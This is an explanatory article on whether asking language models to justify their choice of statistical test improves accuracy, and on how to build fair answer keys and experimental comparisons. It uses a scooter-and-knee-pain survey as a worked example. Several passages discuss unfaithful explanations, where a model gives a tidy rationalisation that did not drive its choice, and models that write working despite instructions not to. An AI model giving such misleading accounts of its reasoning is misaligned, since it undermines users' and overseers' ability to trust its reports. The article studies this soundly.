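# Asking language models to explain their choice of statistical method: effects on accuracy and how to judge the explanations

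## Choosing a statistical method and asking a model to explain the choice

A statistical method is a procedure for drawing conclusions from data, and each method gives trustworthy results only when certain assumptions about the data and the study are true. Researchers usually learn to choose a method from courses, textbooks or a statistician colleague. Many now ask a large language model, a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that writes text in reply to a request (the prompt), and they often ask it to explain its choice. They may hope that writing out reasons leads the model to choose a better method, and that reading those reasons helps them notice a bad one.

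In *ChatGPT as a Tool for Biostatisticians*, Dobler, Binder and colleagues (2025) asked o4-mini, an OpenAI model, to combine data from many studies on how often an early form of breast cancer returned after different treatments. They told the model to settle all methodological questions itself and added "Show your step-by-step reasoning". They ran the same prompt in ten separate chats. Nearly all ten analyses looked technically sound, but no two gave the same results. Dobler and colleagues stress that such data have no single correct model, so the differences do not prove that nine of the analyses were wrong. But a reader who saw only one chat would probably have found its reasoning sound and had no hint that the other chats gave different results.

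### How analysts choose a test

Much everyday data analysis consists of hypothesis tests. The analyst starts from a null hypothesis, usually that two things are unrelated or that two groups do not differ. The analyst then computes a test statistic, a number that measures how far the data depart from what the null hypothesis predicts. The p-value is the probability of a departure at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. The analyst rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below a level set in advance, usually 0.05. A p-value of 0.03 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true, and a p-value of 0.30 does not show that it is true, only that the data give little reason to reject it.

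The calculation behind a p-value relies on conditions, which are facts about the data or study design that must hold for the test to be valid or preferable. Textbooks also call them assumptions or prerequisites. Software will compute a p-value even for a badly chosen test, often without a warning, so the analyst has to check the conditions separately.

Guides for medical researchers agree on most of what to check. *The panacea statistical toolbox of a biomedical peer reviewer* names the research question, the type of data and the number of groups as the main factors. *Choosing statistical test* lists six questions to answer beforehand, among them how each variable is measured, whether the observations are independent, and whether the hypothesis concerns a comparison or a relationship. For simple comparisons the answers lead to a short list of tests:

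| Outcome | Groups | Common tests |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Two independent | Unpaired t-test, Wilcoxon rank-sum test |
| Numerical | Two paired | Paired t-test, Wilcoxon signed-rank test, sign test |
| Numerical | More than two independent | One-way analysis of variance, Kruskal–Wallis test |
| Two categories | Two independent | Chi-square test, Fisher's exact test |
| Two categories | Two paired | McNemar's test |

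Data are paired when each measurement in one group corresponds to a particular measurement in the other, as when a doctor records the same patients' blood pressure before and after treatment. If the measurements came from two separate sets of patients, the groups would be independent. The distinction is easy to miss because both kinds of data can look the same in a spreadsheet with two columns of numbers. An analyst can tell them apart only by knowing how the researchers collected the data.

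Most rows of the table still offer a choice, which depends on the sample size and the distribution of the values. The t-test compares averages, and *Operating with Data*, a guide for heart surgeons, lists it among the tests that assume a normal distribution (a bell curve). The Wilcoxon and Kruskal–Wallis tests use the rank order of the values and do not make this assumption. The guide also recommends tests of this kind for small samples. This advice is simplified, since a t-test can still work on quite skewed data when the sample is large, because the average of many values is almost normally distributed even if the values themselves are not. Two competent analysts can therefore choose different tests after looking at the same histogram.

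In *How to choose the right statistical test?*, Nayak and Hazra (2011) advise researchers to choose the analysis while planning the study, before any data exist. An analyst who chooses afterwards can try several tests and keep the one that gives the p-value they prefer. Someone who uploads a finished dataset and asks a model for a suitable test is choosing later than Nayak and Hazra advise.

### A worked example: scooters and knee pain

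*Can Large Language Models Replace Statistical Software?* (Staudt, 2026) uses a survey in which 134 primary-school children aged 8 to 12 in Chur, Switzerland, reported whether they rode a kick scooter and whether they had knee pain. Of the 114 riders, 59 (52%) reported knee pain, compared with 6 of the 20 non-riders (30%). The null hypothesis is that riding and knee pain are unrelated.

Both variables have two categories and the riders and non-riders are different children, so the table above leaves the chi-square test and Fisher's exact test. The chi-square test compares each observed count with an expected count, the number of children one would expect in that cell if the null hypothesis were true. Overall, 69 of the 134 children had no knee pain. If riding made no difference, the same share of the 20 non-riders should have no pain, which gives 20 × 69 / 134 = 10.3 children. The general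 rule is row total times column total, divided by the grand total. The other three cells follow in the same way: 114 × 69 / 134 = 58.7, 20 × 65 / 134 = 9.7 and 114 × 65 / 134 = 55.3. Expected counts stand in brackets:

| | Non-riders | Riders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No knee pain | 14 (10.3) | 55 (58.7) | 69 |
| Knee pain | 6 (9.7) | 59 (55.3) | 65 |
| Total | 20 | 114 | 134 |

The test statistic adds up, over the four cells, the squared difference between the observed and the expected count divided by the expected count:

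χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Each observed count differs from its expected count by 3.7 children, and the chi-squared statistic is 1.33 + 0.23 + 1.41 + 0.25 = 3.22. The p-value is 0.07, or 0.12 with Yates' correction. Both are above 0.05, so the survey does not give enough evidence to reject the null hypothesis.

Whether the chi-square test was acceptable depends mainly on two conditions. The first is that the expected counts are large enough. The test calculates its p-value from a smooth curve that only approximates the statistic's true distribution, and the approximation is poor when expected counts are small. The usual rule asks for an expected count of at least 5 in every cell. The smallest here is 9.7, so the condition is met. If it had not been, the standard alternative would have been Fisher's exact test, which computes the probability directly.

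The other condition is independence, which means that each child appears in only one cell and no child's answers influence another's. Nobody can confirm this from the counts alone. If the researchers had asked the same children about knee pain before and after they took up scooters, the data would be paired and McNemar's test would apply, even if the four numbers were the same.

Staudt gave the survey data to seven language models, and all seven chose the chi-square test. The quality of their explanations and calculations varied widely, so a correct choice of test is little evidence that the rest of the answer is good.

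### Step-by-step prompting

A language model writes its reply one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, about four characters of English on average. To produce the next token the model computes a probability for every candidate, given the prompt and all the tokens it has written so far. In symbols, the probability of a whole text x of L tokens is a product of such steps:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})

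Each factor depends only on earlier tokens. If a model has already written that the smallest expected count is 9.7, it can use that sentence when it computes the name of the test. If the reply opens with "Use a chi-square test", the model has named the test before writing any reasons, so the written reasons cannot have helped it choose. They can at most lead it to correct itself later in the reply. The opening answer is not necessarily a blind guess, because the network does a great deal of computation before the first token. The common question "Which test should I use, and why?" encourages the model to name the test first.

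Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google (2022) applied the principle in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put eight worked examples in the prompt, each with a question, written steps and then the answer, and models imitated the pattern on new questions. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the accuracy of the largest models more than doubled. Small models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did no better than before. On single-step problems, accuracy improved very little or fell.

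A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the examples in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step", then prompted it a second time for the final answer. With an OpenAI model of the time, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. The phrase did not improve accuracy on everyday-knowledge questions, and on one set of them accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. Researchers call both techniques chain-of-thought prompting, or more plainly, step-by-step prompting. Choosing a statistical test involves both working through conditions and knowing which test goes with which design, so these results do not settle how much step-by-step prompting should help.

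Wei and colleagues also tried putting the reasoning after the answer, and accuracy on GSM8K dropped back to roughly the level without any reasoning. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download. Asking for the answer first cut its accuracy by 22% to 67% in relative terms, depending on the question set, and left it with only about 23% of GSM8K answers correct. The chat models that most analysts use write from left to right, but a diffusion language model fills in all positions of a text gradually, in no fixed order, so it can work out the reasoning before it commits to an answer that appears earlier in the text. The diffusion model that Yu and colleagues focused on lost no more than about 14%.

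These losses would probably differ in size when a model chooses a statistical test, because that takes fewer steps and less intermediate calculation than a word problem. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of order in models that handle both images and text depends on the model's size, its training and the task.

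### Reasoning models

Developers have since trained reasoning models to write out long working before they answer, without being asked. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide for an earlier generation of these models, calls the instructions "think step by step" and "explain your reasoning" unnecessary and warns that the first can sometimes hurt performance. For its later model GPT-5.5, OpenAI advises users to describe the result they want and to leave out step-by-step guidance unless the exact path matters. This is a developer's advice about its own products and isn't specific to statistics, but it reverses the lesson many users took from 2022.

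Users often cannot turn off a model's reasoning. According to *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's guide to its Claude models, "thinking" is always on in Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and the model adjusts how much it thinks to suit the question. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, report that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept a request with reasoning turned off. Adding "explain your choice" to a prompt for one of these models therefore mostly changes what the model writes for the user after reasoning, not whether it reasons first.

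OpenAI's technical guide *Reasoning models* explains that the company hides its models' raw reasoning from users and offers a summary. Anthropic likewise shows only a summary. When an analyst asks a model with hidden reasoning to choose a test and justify it, the model writes the justification after that reasoning, quite possibly after it has settled on the test. This can happen even when the visible reply gives the reasons first and the test last. The justification may repeat the hidden reasons accurately, or it may be a new and tidier account.

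### Right, sound and faithful

A reader can ask whether the method is right, whether the justification is sound, and whether the justification is faithful. The answers can differ, as they do in the scooter survey.

Suppose a model recommends the chi-square test for the 134 children, which is the right method. McNemar's test would be wrong, however well the model explained the choice, because nobody measured the same children twice.

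Suppose the model justifies the chi-square test by saying that every cell of the table contains at least five children. This is true, since the smallest cell contains six, and the test is still the right choice. But the rule applies to expected counts, and the model has checked the observed ones. The mistake would matter in a slightly different survey. If three of the non-riders with knee pain had no pain, and three of the riders without pain had it, the smallest cell would contain only three children. The totals would be the same, so the expected counts would be too, and the chi-square test would still be acceptable, but the model's reason would rule it out. A sound justification identifies the conditions that determine whether the test is suitable, states correctly whether these data meet them, and draws the right conclusion.

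In early arithmetic experiments, Wei and colleagues read 50 correct solutions and found flawed reasoning in only two. But luck seldom produces the exact answer to a word problem, whereas a two-by-two table usually has only two or three candidate methods, so a model can often pick the right one by defaulting to a common choice.

A justification is faithful when the reasons it states are the ones that determined the choice. A plausible justification whose reasons did not determine the choice is a rationalisation. Even a sound justification can be unfaithful if the model chose out of habit. Suppose the model writes, correctly, that the smallest expected count is 9.7 and that the chi-square test is therefore acceptable. It might name the chi-square test for any two-by-two table, because the two so often appear together in the texts it learned from. One could test this with a survey of 30 children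 with only four non-riders, where both expected counts in the non-rider column must fall below 5. If the model still chose the chi-square test, the expected counts would not have determined its first choice either.

In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) similarly distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (how coherent and understandable it appears to people) from its faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the process that produced the answer). An explanation placed before the answer can still be unfaithful, because a model can write coherent steps towards a conclusion that other factors had already fixed. A faithful explanation can also describe a poor choice of method. If a model based its choice on the observed counts and said so, the explanation would be faithful but the choice would be statistically unsound.

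For an analyst making a single decision about one table, a right method with a sound justification may be enough, even if the justification doesn't reflect how the model chose. Faithfulness matters when the analyst uses the explanation to predict the model's next choice. A model that cites expected counts without using them will pick a suitable method for the scooter data but the wrong one for the first small sample.

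## Deciding what counts as a correct choice

To measure how often a model chooses the right method, an evaluator needs an answer key that lists the acceptable methods for each question and the conditions that determine them. Researchers have built keys by applying rules to data, copying the methods of published papers, running statistical software with its default settings, or asking experts to write scenarios with one answer in mind. The same answer can be correct under one key and wrong under another. For example, most textbooks would accept an ordinary chi-square test for the scooter survey, but three models that ran one lost marks because the key came from software that adjusts the test automatically.

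### Rules applied to data

In *Are Large Language Models Good Statisticians?*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2024) introduced StatQA, a set of 11,623 questions about real tables of data. They generated each answer before its question. They collected tables from public repositories and recorded each column's data type and whether its values were normally distributed. A program then picked a method and some columns, checked conditions such as sample size, data type and normality, and ran the method if it met them. The program then put the column names into a template to produce a question. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, rephrased the questions, and two postgraduate students in statistics reviewed them all.

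StatQA has five types of task:

| Task | Typical question | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation analysis | Do two numerical variables rise and fall together? | Pearson, Spearman, Kendall and partial correlation |
| Contingency table test | Are two categorical variables related? | Chi-square, Fisher's exact and Mantel–Haenszel tests |
| Distribution compliance test | Do these values follow a normal distribution? | Shapiro–Wilk, Anderson–Darling, Lilliefors and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests |
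| Variance test | Are two variables equally spread out? | Mood, Levene, Bartlett and F-tests |
| Descriptive statistics | What is the average? | Mean, median, standard deviation and others |

No task compares the averages of two groups, so the t-test and the Wilcoxon tests, which are among the most common choices in medical research, do not appear.

The model doesn't see the data. It gets the column names, the number of rows, each column's data type and a label for normality, and it must name the relevant columns and every applicable method from a list. Zhu and colleagues score the answers by exact match:

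Acc(C, M) = (1/N) Σ 1(Ĉᵢ = Cᵢ and M̂ᵢ = Mᵢ)

Here N is the number of questions, Cᵢ and Mᵢ are the correct columns and methods for question i, and Ĉᵢ and M̂ᵢ are the model's selections. The term 1(…) equals 1 if both sets match completely and 0 otherwise. A model that names two of three acceptable methods scores 0 on that question, as does one that names all three and adds a wrong one. This is a sensible way to test whether a model can identify when each method is no longer suitable. For an analyst who needs one usable test, a score that accepts any one of the correct methods would be more useful.

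Zhu and colleagues label a question "hard" if at least one method for that kind of problem fails a condition, and "easy" if all of them pass. Of the questions, 7,401 (64%) are easy. A model can get the methods right on an easy question by listing every method for that kind of problem without checking any conditions, so only the 4,222 hard questions test whether it applies them.

### Do StatQA's rules hold?

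The rules for correlation are the easiest to examine, because Zhu and colleagues print examples at three sample sizes:

| Data | Rows | Accepted methods |
|---|---|---|
| Tree sales | 14 | Kendall |
| Advertising budgets and sales | 200 | Pearson, Spearman, Kendall |
| Traits of Pokémon (video-game creatures) | 721 | Pearson, Spearman |

Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Spearman's does the same with ranks in place of the values. Kendall's compares the number of pairs of observations that run in the same order on both variables with the number that run in opposite orders. Zhu and colleagues told some of the models that Kendall's correlation is suitable for small samples. It is, but it is also suitable for large ones, because counting pairs works just as well with 721 rows as with 200.

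Excluding Pearson's correlation from the tree data is harder to defend. Its usual significance test is exact even in a sample of 14 if the two variables are jointly normal, and StatQA labels both columns as normal. A model that recommended Pearson's correlation for this reason would score zero. The key also doesn't reflect some of the wording. The advertising question is about a linear correlation, which is what Pearson's measures, but the key requires all three coefficients. These can differ a good deal. For a similar question about library use, they were 0.16, 0.46 and 0.30.

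Another StatQA question asks whether the variances of height and weight differ among Pokémon. Height is in metres and weight in kilograms, so the variances are in square metres and square kilograms. Comparing them makes no sense, and a good statistician would have refused the question. Recording the same heights in centimetres would make their variance 10,000 times larger. The answer key still counts the Mood and Levene tests as correct, presumably because both columns are numerical and the program did not check units. Zhu and colleagues use this question to illustrate an applicability error, which means choosing a method from the right family when the data do not meet its conditions. In this case, the model had added two tests that require normal data. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their generated questions may lack meaningful content.

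The guidance reserves Fisher's exact test for small samples, but the key requires it for tables with 309 and 649 rows, so a model that followed the guidance would lose the point. The key is better supported, since *Operating with Data* advises that Fisher's test is never wrong for unpaired data.

StatQA's column information also omits how the data were collected. One question compares the variability of crop production in Nigeria and Bangladesh, using a table with four rows and a column for the year. Harvests in successive years are unlikely to be independent, and the two countries' figures are paired by year. The key accepts all four variance tests, which assume independent observations. A key built from rules takes little work to produce and is consistent, but a faulty rule will cause the same error in every question it applies to.

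### Methods copied from published papers

Published studies can supply an answer key, because researchers chose their analyses for real data with full knowledge of the design. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Selecting Appropriate Statistical Tests*, Paolella and Tadinada (2026) used the analyses in 40 medical articles, ten each from randomised trials, cohort studies, case-control studies and systematic reviews. They asked the free versions of four chatbots what type of statistical test they would run to achieve each article's main objective. They counted an answer as correct if it named the article's own test or a statistically equivalent one. ChatGPT was correct for 30 of the 40 articles, Gemini for 32, and Copilot and Grok for 34 each.

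Paolella and Tadinada ran each prompt once. One reviewer scored the answers, and a senior colleague looked over the first set, so a gap of four articles is too small to rank the chatbots. All four chatbots did worst on systematic reviews, with five or six correct out of ten, often because they suggested a general regression model where the article had used a more specific method.

Some of the mismatches may not be chatbot errors. A study's objective seldom states whether the groups were paired, how large the sample was or how skewed the outcome was, so a chatbot has to guess facts that the researchers knew. The researchers may also have chosen a poor method. Paolella and Tadinada warn that medical papers often contain statistical errors and that agreement with a paper doesn't prove a method correct.

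*The saga of the many studies*, a critique of research linking mitochondrial DNA to breast cancer, describes a study that shows the problem. The researchers found one genetic lineage in 69 of 104 patients and 60 of 114 people without the disease. They reported an ordinary chi-square test, with p = 0.0396. Fisher's exact test gives 0.0532, just above the usual limit of 0.05. The critique suggests that the researchers picked the convenient statistic. An evaluator who copied their choice into an answer key would reward a model for choosing the test whose result looks significant, and might mark Fisher's test as wrong. The critique's claim that the samples are too small for a chi-square test is also questionable, because the smallest expected count is 42, far above the usual minimum of 5.

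### Software defaults and Yates' correction

An evaluator can also run the analysis in standard software and use the output as the answer key. This works well for checking arithmetic but less well for choices that the software applies silently, such as Yates' correction.

Counts are whole numbers, so the chi-square statistic moves in jumps, unlike the smooth curve that supplies its p-value. Yates' correction allows for this by reducing each difference between observed and expected counts by half a unit:

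χ² (corrected) = Σ (|observed − expected| − 0.5)² / expected

In the scooter survey, each difference shrinks from 3.70 to 3.20. The statistic falls from 3.22 to 2.41, and the p-value rises from 0.07 to 0.12.

Staudt ran the test in Python and R, both of which applied the correction, and used the resulting test statistic of 2.41 and p-value of 0.12 as the reference. The three strongest models reported 3.22 and 0.07. Staudt gave them a B instead of an A for their statistical values and cited the missing correction as the main reason no model could replace statistical software. But the models had correctly run the uncorrected test, which many statisticians prefer.

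Statisticians disagree about whether to use the continuity correction. *Consumer Research with Projective Techniques* (2024) repeats the traditional advice to use it for two-by-two tables. A bibliographic note on Campbell (2007), *Chi-Squared and Fisher-Irwin Tests of Two-by-Two Tables*, reports that a textbook by Armitage advises never using it for such tables.

The dispute is partly about Fisher's exact test. Yates' correction brings the chi-square p-value close to Fisher's, which people who regard the exact test as the standard see as an advantage. Others think both tests are too cautious. *On the incorrect use of Carlisle's method for dichotomous variables* (2022) gives an example with two groups of 100 patients, where each patient has a 5% chance of answering "yes". When the null hypothesis is true, an ideal p-value averages 0.5, but the corrected chi-square p-value averages 0.67. A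 test whose p-values are too high will miss more real differences. *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables* describes 70 years of controversy over Fisher's test and points out that many of the criticisms also apply to Yates' correction.

A default setting cannot settle whether to apply the correction, and an R user can switch it off with a single option. A fair answer key for the scooter survey would accept the test with or without the correction, and the model should be asked to state which version it used.

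### Scenarios with one intended answer

Experts can avoid many of these disputes by writing the questions themselves. For *Evaluating the Accuracy and Explanatory Quality of Large Language Models* (2025), Shukla, Pandey and colleagues had five people with expertise in biostatistics prepare 20 scenarios, each designed to avoid ambiguity and each with a different intended test. They asked six chatbots to choose a test for each scenario and briefly explain why. The chatbots chose the intended test every time, but the experts' ratings of the explanations varied.

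This kind of key is easy to defend, but if a model already scores perfectly, a better prompt can't raise its accuracy. Clear wording can also make the right test easier to identify. For example, a scenario which says that the same patients gave two measurements and that the differences are not normally distributed points almost directly to the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Real users often leave out such facts because they don't know which ones matter.

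Questions with an intended answer can still be difficult. In *Benchmarking Language Models for Statistical Problem Formulation*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked models to identify the type of statistical problem in 1,013 samples from five textbooks and a library of case studies. The best model reached 72.0% accuracy when choosing among 85 fine-grained categories. Other tasks have no standard answer. *StatABench* (2026) includes 30 such open tasks, adapted from mathematical modelling contests, and keeps them separate from its 404 problems with fixed answers. Analysing the breast cancer data that Dobler and colleagues gave to o4-mini is also an open task, so an evaluator should not mark the model's choice of method against a single answer.

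### Conditions that statisticians dispute

Even simple conditions have competing versions. *Statistics decrypted* gives the conventional minimum expected count of 5 for two-by-two tables. LibreTexts' *Small Numbers in Chi Square and GTests* calls this rule a leftover from when exact tests required tedious calculation. *Consumer Research with Projective Techniques* lists two alternatives. Haber's rule requires every expected count to be at least 5 and at least a tenth of the sample size. The other, for tests with Yates' correction, requires expected counts above 3.9 in samples of up to 500. The scooter survey's smallest expected count, 9.7, satisfies the conventional rule and the 3.9 rule but not Haber's, which requires at least 13.4 for this sample.

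Normality causes more trouble because many choices seem to depend on it. Many researchers run a normality test first, then use a t-test if the data pass and a rank test such as the Wilcoxon if they fail. Frumento (2023) objects in *Against normality testing* that real data are never exactly normal, so whether they pass depends largely on the sample size. Frumento applied the Shapiro–Wilk test, a common normality test, to 292 variables from datasets supplied with R. It rejected normality for 24% of the variables with at most 30 observations and 72% of those with more than 50. None of the 14 variables with more than 250 observations passed, even though a t-test needs normality least in large samples.

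The same problem affects StatQA's labels. The four crop figures for each country count as normal, but a test on four values can hardly ever reject normality. StatQA's tables average 6,228 rows, and at that size almost any real variable would fail a normality test. Normality matters for the Bartlett test and the F-test for variances, which can give misleading results on non-normal data, but the label partly reflects the size of the table.

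Rochon, Gondan and Kieser (2012), in *To test or not to test*, measured how much harm the preliminary test does. They drew pairs of samples from the same strongly skewed population, so that every significant difference was a false alarm. With 30 values per group, a t-test without a preliminary test gave false alarms in 4.7% of cases, close to the intended 5%. The rate rose to 15.3% among pairs in which both samples had passed a normality test at the 0.05 level, because samples that look normal are unrepresentative of a skewed population. But such pairs are rare, and the whole procedure, which used a rank test for all other pairs, had a false-alarm rate of 4.8%. They conclude that preliminary testing is formally incorrect but does little harm in practice, at least in the cases they examined. *Probability Models in Statistical Data Analysis* (2020) describes the wider research as mixed and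 calls it surprising that so many authors advise against such checks.

Knowing that data are skewed does not settle the choice either. Frumento shifted one group by half a standard deviation and found that the Wilcoxon test usually detected the difference more often than the t-test when the data were skewed. Rochon and colleagues found the opposite using skewed groups that differed in spread as well as average. With 30 values per group, the t-test detected the difference in 72% of cases and the Wilcoxon test in 61%. The choice also depends on what is being compared. If a hospital wants to know whether average cost per patient differs between two wards, the t-test compares those averages directly, which the Wilcoxon test does not. For two independent groups of moderate size, an answer key should normally accept both tests unless the question specifies what to compare or the data contain extreme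 outliers.

### Writing the key

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by including more than the name of a test in the answer key. The following steps are best finished before anyone sees a model's answers, so the answers cannot influence the key.

1. State what the question asks and how the researchers collected the data. Discard the question if no method could give a meaningful answer, as with height and weight.
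2. Record the full acceptable set, including variants such as the chi-square test with and without Yates' correction. Decide whether the model must name the whole set or only one member.
3. For each excluded method, record the deciding condition and the fact that violates it. "Smallest expected count 2.35" is something a marker can check, whereas "sample too small" is not.
4. Note where experts disagree. Accept every method with a respectable defence, and leave the question out of the accuracy score if nothing remains to exclude.
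5. Make sure that the model receives the deciding facts. StatQA gives only the number of rows, from which no model can calculate expected counts.

### Building a matched pair

An evaluator can test whether a model has used a condition by writing a matched pair, two versions of a question that differ only in that condition. The correct method changes in some pairs and stays the same in others.

The scooter survey gives a simple pair. Keep the wording and the design, but shrink the table to roughly a quarter of its size (expected counts in brackets):

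| | Non-riders | Riders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No knee pain | 4 (2.65) | 14 (15.35) | 18 |
| Knee pain | 1 (2.35) | 15 (13.65) | 16 |
| Total | 5 | 29 | 34 |

The share of riders with knee pain is still 52%. The smallest expected count is now 5 × 16 / 34 = 2.35, which fails all three versions of the rule above. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.34, compared with 0.19 for the ordinary chi-square test and 0.41 with Yates' correction. The key for the pair would look like this:

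| | 134 children | 34 children |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Chi-square test, with or without Yates' correction; Fisher's exact test | Fisher's exact test |
| Exclude | McNemar's test: riders and non-riders are different children | McNemar's test: same reason. Chi-square test: smallest expected count is 2.35 |
| Disputed | Yates' correction; Haber's stricter minimum | Whether a modified chi-square test is still usable |

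The last entry is included because Campbell's small-sample recommendations involve a chi-square test that multiplies the statistic by (N − 1)/N. To make the exclusion less debatable, an evaluator could reduce the non-riders to two and keep the other totals close to these, which would bring the smallest expected count below 1.

If a model picks the chi-square test both times, it has failed to respond to the change. Picking Fisher's test both times is not a mistake, but it doesn't show that the model used the expected counts. Switching from chi-square to Fisher's is better evidence, though the model may only be responding to the small total of 34. To check, the evaluator can add another table of 34 children, again with 18 children without knee pain and 16 with it, but with 17 riders and 17 non-riders. The expected counts are then 9 and 8, so the chi-square test is acceptable again under the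 conventional rule, and a model that rejects it on the grounds that an expected count is below 5 has not done the calculation.

The evaluator can make a sharper pair by keeping the four original counts but switching to the before-and-after design mentioned earlier. That design calls for McNemar's test and rules out both the chi-square test and Fisher's, so the two versions share no acceptable test.

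## Setting up a fair comparison between explaining and not explaining

Once an evaluator has an answer key, they can ask a model the same questions with and without a request for reasoning. The gain from the request is the difference in selection accuracy, which is the share of questions on which the model picks a method the key accepts. Getting answers without reasoning is difficult because many models write out their working even when the prompt forbids it. Both sets of answers then contain reasoning, which makes the measured gain too small.

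### The five arms

Experimenters call each version of the treatment an arm. For the scooter survey, a full comparison would have five:

| Arm | What the evaluator does | What the model can write before it names a test |
|---|---|---|
| Forced direct answer | Begins the reply with "The test is" and stops the model a few words later | Nothing |
| Requested direct answer | Asks for the name of the test only | Full working, if it ignores the request |
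| Answer, then reason | Asks for the test first and the explanation second | Nothing, if it keeps to the order |
| Reason, then answer | Asks the model to work through the conditions and then name the test | Full working |
| Built-in reasoning | Asks for the name only, with the model's reasoning mode switched on | Long working, often hidden |

Reasoning mode must be off in the first four arms, or all five will contain reasoning. On a flagship model that no longer lets the evaluator turn it off, the evaluator can only measure what a visible explanation adds to hidden reasoning.

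The choice of arms depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Comparing reasoning first with a forced answer shows how much written working adds to the model's immediate response. Comparing reasoning first with a requested answer shows what a user gains over asking only for the name of a test. Comparing explanations given before and after the answer is useful because both replies contain an explanation, but only one given before the answer can affect the choice.

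*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) used three of these arms to ask small open models about affordable housing. When the models chose first and explained afterwards, two of them gave the same answer as in the direct arm at least 96% of the time, and the third did so 79% of the time. When they explained first, agreement with the direct arm fell to between 65% and 79%. Explaining first therefore changed the models' choices, but the experiment can't show whether it improved them, because survey opinions have no correct answer.

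An evaluator can also set the order of the answer and the explanation by accident. As Yu and colleagues point out, software often collects replies in a template with fixed fields. If the field for the method comes before the field for the reasons, the model has to answer first, even if it has been instructed to think step by step.

### How often "direct" answers contain reasoning

Ariel and colleagues found that only four of 20 published comparisons had constrained the direct answer. They then measured how much that constraint matters. Their main experiment tested 29 open-weight models (which anyone can download) with up to 35 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They repeated it on six larger models and on Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship, with its reasoning mode off.

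The questions came from four benchmarks: GSM8K; MATH-500, which contains competition mathematics problems; BIG-Bench Hard, which tests logic and language; and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. None of them tests the choice of a statistical method. The researchers prompted each model to reason step by step, asked it to answer directly, and forced it to answer directly, using 24 randomly drawn prompt templates with different wording and layouts. To force an answer, they opened the answer box in the model's reply and allowed at most 16 more tokens, or 64 on HotpotQA.

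When asked for the final answer "without any working", the 29 models still gave long answers, defined as more than 16 tokens, to 43% of the GSM8K and MATH-500 questions and 32% of those in BIG-Bench Hard. In a further test on mathematics, the models were told not to show working "under any circumstances", and about a third of the GSM8K answers were still long. Individual models ranged from 0% to 100%.

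A long answer doesn't always contain reasoning. In a sample of replies, a model judge found a reasoning step in 63% of the long answers on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with at most 1% of short answers. Most of the long answers without a reasoning step only added other text, such as a restatement of the question.

The measured benefit of step-by-step prompting can depend heavily on the baseline. On 398 MATH-500 questions, it raised Qwen4-Max's accuracy by 2.7 points over its requested answers and by 16.0 points over its forced answers. The 2.7-point gain may understate how much the model needs to reason in writing, because 79% of its requested answers were long and, in a smaller sample, every long answer that the judge read contained a reasoning step.

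The distortion also affects comparisons between models, because some models do far more unrequested reasoning than others. For every pair of models, Ariel and colleagues recorded which one gained more from step-by-step prompting. Switching from the requested to the forced baseline reversed the order in 20% of pairs on GSM8K, 21% on MATH-500, 18% on BIG-Bench Hard and 21% on HotpotQA. Changing the prompt template reversed far fewer pairs on the first three benchmarks.

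### Correcting for long answers

A simple correction estimates one gain from the other. Let C be a model's accuracy with step-by-step prompting, F its accuracy when forced to answer directly, R its accuracy when asked to, and w the share of its requested answers that are long. Suppose that long answers are as accurate as step-by-step ones and short answers are as accurate as forced ones. Then:

R ≈ wC + (1 − w)F, so C − R ≈ (1 − w)(C − F)

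For Qwen4-Max this gives 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points, close to the observed 2.7. The correction needs no answer key beyond the one used to measure C and F, since w comes from counting tokens. The table below shows results for the same model on 100 questions from each benchmark, with gains in points:

| Benchmark | Long requested answers | Gain over requested | Gain over forced | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
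| GSM8K | 76% | 1.4 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| MATH-500 | 76% | 3.3 | 15.0 | 3.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39% | 8.0 | 16.2 | 9.9 |
| HotpotQA (long = over 64 tokens) | 1% | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Across the panel, the correction cut misordered model pairs from 84 to 24 out of 406 on MATH-500, and from 83 to 48 on GSM8K. It did not help on HotpotQA. Many answers there are long names, so only 20% of the answers over 16 tokens contained reasoning. Raising the limit to 64 tokens missed most of the answers that did contain reasoning. Step-by-step prompting also improved on forced answers by a median of only 0.7 points on this benchmark, so small differences were enough to reorder the models.

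Questions about statistical methods could have the same problem. "Chi-square test" is short, but "Kruskal–Wallis test followed by Dunn's test with a Bonferroni correction" may well exceed 16 tokens without any reasoning, and so may a StatQA answer that lists columns and several methods. An evaluator should base the token limit on the longest answer in the key and read a sample of the replies instead of relying on their length.

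### Neither baseline is neutral

Forcing an answer by beginning the model's reply for it does more than remove the reasoning. One model in the panel, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, almost never wrote working when asked for a direct answer, yet its MATH-500 score rose, for unclear reasons, from 36.2% with requested answers to 50.7% with forced ones.

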